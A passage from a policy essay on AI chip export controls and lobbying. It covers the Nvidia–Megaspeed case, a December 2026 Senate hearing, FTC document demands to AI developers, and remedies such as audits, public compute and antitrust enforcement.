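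Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed two months before the email, so it had few sales there left to protect. But it still had a wider interest in the outcome, because proof that its checks had failed would strengthen the case for tracking chips or banning sales. The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed may matter more than the transfer. By mid-November the company was still not on the Commerce Department's list of restricted companies.

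This does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving regulatory capture. The public has a report of an attempt to get information, but no document showing what Nvidia wanted an official to do or that an official did it. The emails and a record of Kessler's conversations with Nvidia would help most. Nvidia's lobbying disclosures would not help, because contacts about an investigation are exempt from disclosure.

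### The Senate hearing

Jensen Huang was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage* on December 3, 2026. He said chip smuggling happened further down Nvidia's supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell finished systems to data centres, and the data centres may rent those systems to someone else. Huang said the people who finally use the chips are "not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

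Huang's point about supply chains is fair, but it also suits Nvidia, because a company that is not responsible for its customers' customers can keep selling without investigating them. Huang said Nvidia was still looking into companies linked to Megaspeed, including some it had learned about only from recent press reports.

Warren's claims went well beyond the evidence made public so far. In her opening statement, transcribed in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026), she accused Huang of lying repeatedly and listed a $1 million donation to Trump's inauguration, another $1 million to dine with him and a $25 million pledge towards his White House ballroom. She suggested this money explained the administration's reluctance to stop chip sales. Other AI companies and executives also gave to the inauguration, and Congress is now close to restricting Nvidia's sales, so the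 donations have not given the company lasting protection.

She also said that Nvidia had sold China nearly a million advanced chips. That figure may come from the Commerce Department's licence records, which also include AMD's chips and show approvals, not shipments.

Huang revealed that Trump telephoned him twice in November, during his brief absence as Nvidia's chief executive, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. Lobbying reports do not cover this kind of access. The contacts may have been about keeping a valuable company stable, with no connection to export licences, but they show how personally the administration was involved with a company it regulates.

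The inquiries also cover Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, because US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence and because the relationship could have affected Nvidia's checks on a customer. Huang told senators that he did not believe she was a spy and that he had not volunteered information about the relationship to Nvidia's board.

A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That is an important statement in Nvidia's favour, but it came from an administration whose dealings with the company are under investigation by senior Democrats on two other committees, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*. Democrats are also asking whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials affected the Megaspeed case, and Lutnick's family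 finances are under separate scrutiny (Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026)). The Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he fails to appear on December 17.

### The FTC subpoenas and the antitrust exemption

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the developers rather than the chip seller. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) first reported that the FTC sent legal demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The FTC also plans to make executives testify. Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over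 rogue AI safety incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively".

These demands concern possible harm to consumers, not chips or lobbying. They could still help to test the companies' arguments, because both developers have based policy proposals on what they know about their own models' dangers. Investigators will be able to see whether internal documents describe the risks differently from the marketing or the policy papers. The public may not be able to, because the FTC normally keeps such documents confidential unless it brings a case.

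Senators have tried to relax competition law for AI companies. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence legislation earlier in the year. By October, AI developers were lobbying on antitrust themselves.

Such an exemption could benefit the public. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, and an agreement between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to slow their research might count as one. In Gan's model of AI races, no developer slows down enough on its own, so both the public and the developers have a reason to want such agreements. But companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, customers or how many chips each will buy. In 2015, Congress let companies share information about cyber-attacks without breaking antitrust law, but gave no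 protection to price-fixing or dividing up markets. An AI exemption could cover safety tests and agreed limits on research in the same way, with a government official present at the meetings.

### Congressional review of chip licences

If a few officials can approve an export in private, a company needs to persuade only those officials. The AI OVERWATCH Act would make this harder by giving Congress 30 days to block some chip licences. The main drawbacks are delay and the risk that a foreign customer will buy elsewhere.

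Congress has had a similar power over large arms sales since the 1970s and has never blocked one by passing a resolution. In 2019 it voted to stop sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions. The power has sometimes changed what was sold, as in 1986, when President Reagan dropped Stinger missiles from a Saudi arms package. The Senate then upheld his veto of the resolution against the sale by a single vote.

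Publishing chip export licences might achieve more than giving Congress the power to block them. After a House panel released the Commerce Department's licence records, anyone could compare the buyers with the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Congress, like the Commerce Department, is open to lobbying, and its members, unlike Commerce officials, need campaign donations. Congressional review works best when voters and rival companies can also see the licences.

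### Disclosure of chip holdings and contracts

When a developer advises a government on chip exports, officials may not know how many chips it uses, what it has promised to pay for more or whether it owns shares in a chip maker. A rule could require any company that lobbies on chip exports to disclose this information. Companies already keep such records, so reporting them would take little work. The larger drawback is that competitors could learn a company's prices and plans, though the company could report ranges or give the details only to the government.

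The disclosures in Anthropic's prospectus let outsiders separate firm commitments from spending the company could cancel. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet do that for OpenAI.

People who know about a conflict of interest do not necessarily allow for it well. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosing chip holdings would therefore help most if officials also had another source of advice.

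### Independent technical staff

Officials who can't judge a technical claim have to trust the company that makes it, and a false claim can sway them more than donations would. The most direct remedy is to have government experts who can make their own estimates.

The United States once had such a body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which employed scientists and engineers to advise Congress from 1972 until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Towards the end it cost about $20 million a year, not much more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have spent on lobbying in 2026. Members of both parties used its reports, but it is hard to measure how many bad decisions it prevented. Its closure also shows that a legislature can stop funding advice it doesn't like.

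There is some evidence from AI that government testing helps. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's model against American ones, officials no longer had to rely on what American competitors said about the model's safeguards. The hardest part is paying engineers enough to stay. A government that loses its best engineers to the companies they assess will keep needing those companies' help, and engineers who hope to move may be reluctant to criticise a future employer.

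### Outside audits

A company may be the only source for a fact that affects policy. Warren said that Huang had claimed to have counted all of Megaspeed's chips, and that some of them were reportedly turning up in Shanghai. An inspector independent of both Nvidia and Megaspeed could have made the count more believable or shown that it was wrong.

The value of an audit depends on who chooses the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories traditionally hired and paid the firms that checked their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that placed some factories, chosen at random, under a different system. Their auditors were randomly assigned, received a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for one pollutant,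 but the true figure was 59%. The new system made false reports of compliance 80% less likely, and factories cut their pollution.

AI models and chip fleets are harder to inspect than a chimney, and few people have the skills to do it, so good audits would be expensive. Auditors would also need access to valuable secrets. But the lesson about payment should still apply. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside evaluators, and it will be much weaker if the developers select and pay them.

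### Publicly owned compute

Academic researchers who want to test a leading developer's claims often need chips they can't afford. If the developer provides the chips, the researchers may hesitate to publish unwelcome findings. Government-owned computers would give them another source of computing power.

A federal task force proposed a national AI research resource in 2023 and estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. That is only 5% to 7% of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, and public projects are still tiny compared with the industry's. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which together provide about 0.3% as much computing power as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Researchers can use a machine of that size to test published models and study export data, but not to reproduce a leading training run.

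There is little evidence yet on whether public computing makes AI policy more independent. Human genetics offers encouraging evidence about shared research resources in general. The economist Heidi Williams found that genes whose sequences a private company had controlled for a time attracted 20% to 30% less later research and product development than genes that were public from the start. But chips are harder to share, because a gene sequence can be copied for almost nothing, while a chip that one researcher is using is unavailable to others. Public computing also requires buying more chips, so Nvidia has a commercial reason to support it.

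### Antitrust enforcement

Antitrust law limits what a company can do to its competitors, whether or not the company has persuaded a government to help. The law could stop a cloud provider from denying chips to a rival developer, or a chip seller from punishing customers who buy elsewhere. The FTC staff's 2025 report on cloud partnerships identified risks of this kind.

Regulators had one fairly clear success in the chip industry. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors use. The FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned it two months later. The FTC was not solely responsible, since regulators in Britain and the European Union had also raised concerns. Arm stayed independent and kept supplying Nvidia's rivals.

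Breaking up or restraining an existing company takes much longer than stopping a merger. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and won in August 2024. A judge decided on remedies in September 2025 and did not order Google to sell its Chrome browser. Leading AI chips stay useful for training the best models for about four years, so a case over access to them could take longer than that.

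Antitrust enforcement can keep companies' interests from converging, though it cannot stop them from lobbying. Officials heard both sides of the argument over chips partly because Nvidia and Anthropic had different businesses and were willing to attack each other in public. If a developer merged with its chip supplier, or if a broad antitrust exemption let the leading companies agree on their policies in private, the government would lose some of the best-informed critics of each company's advice.
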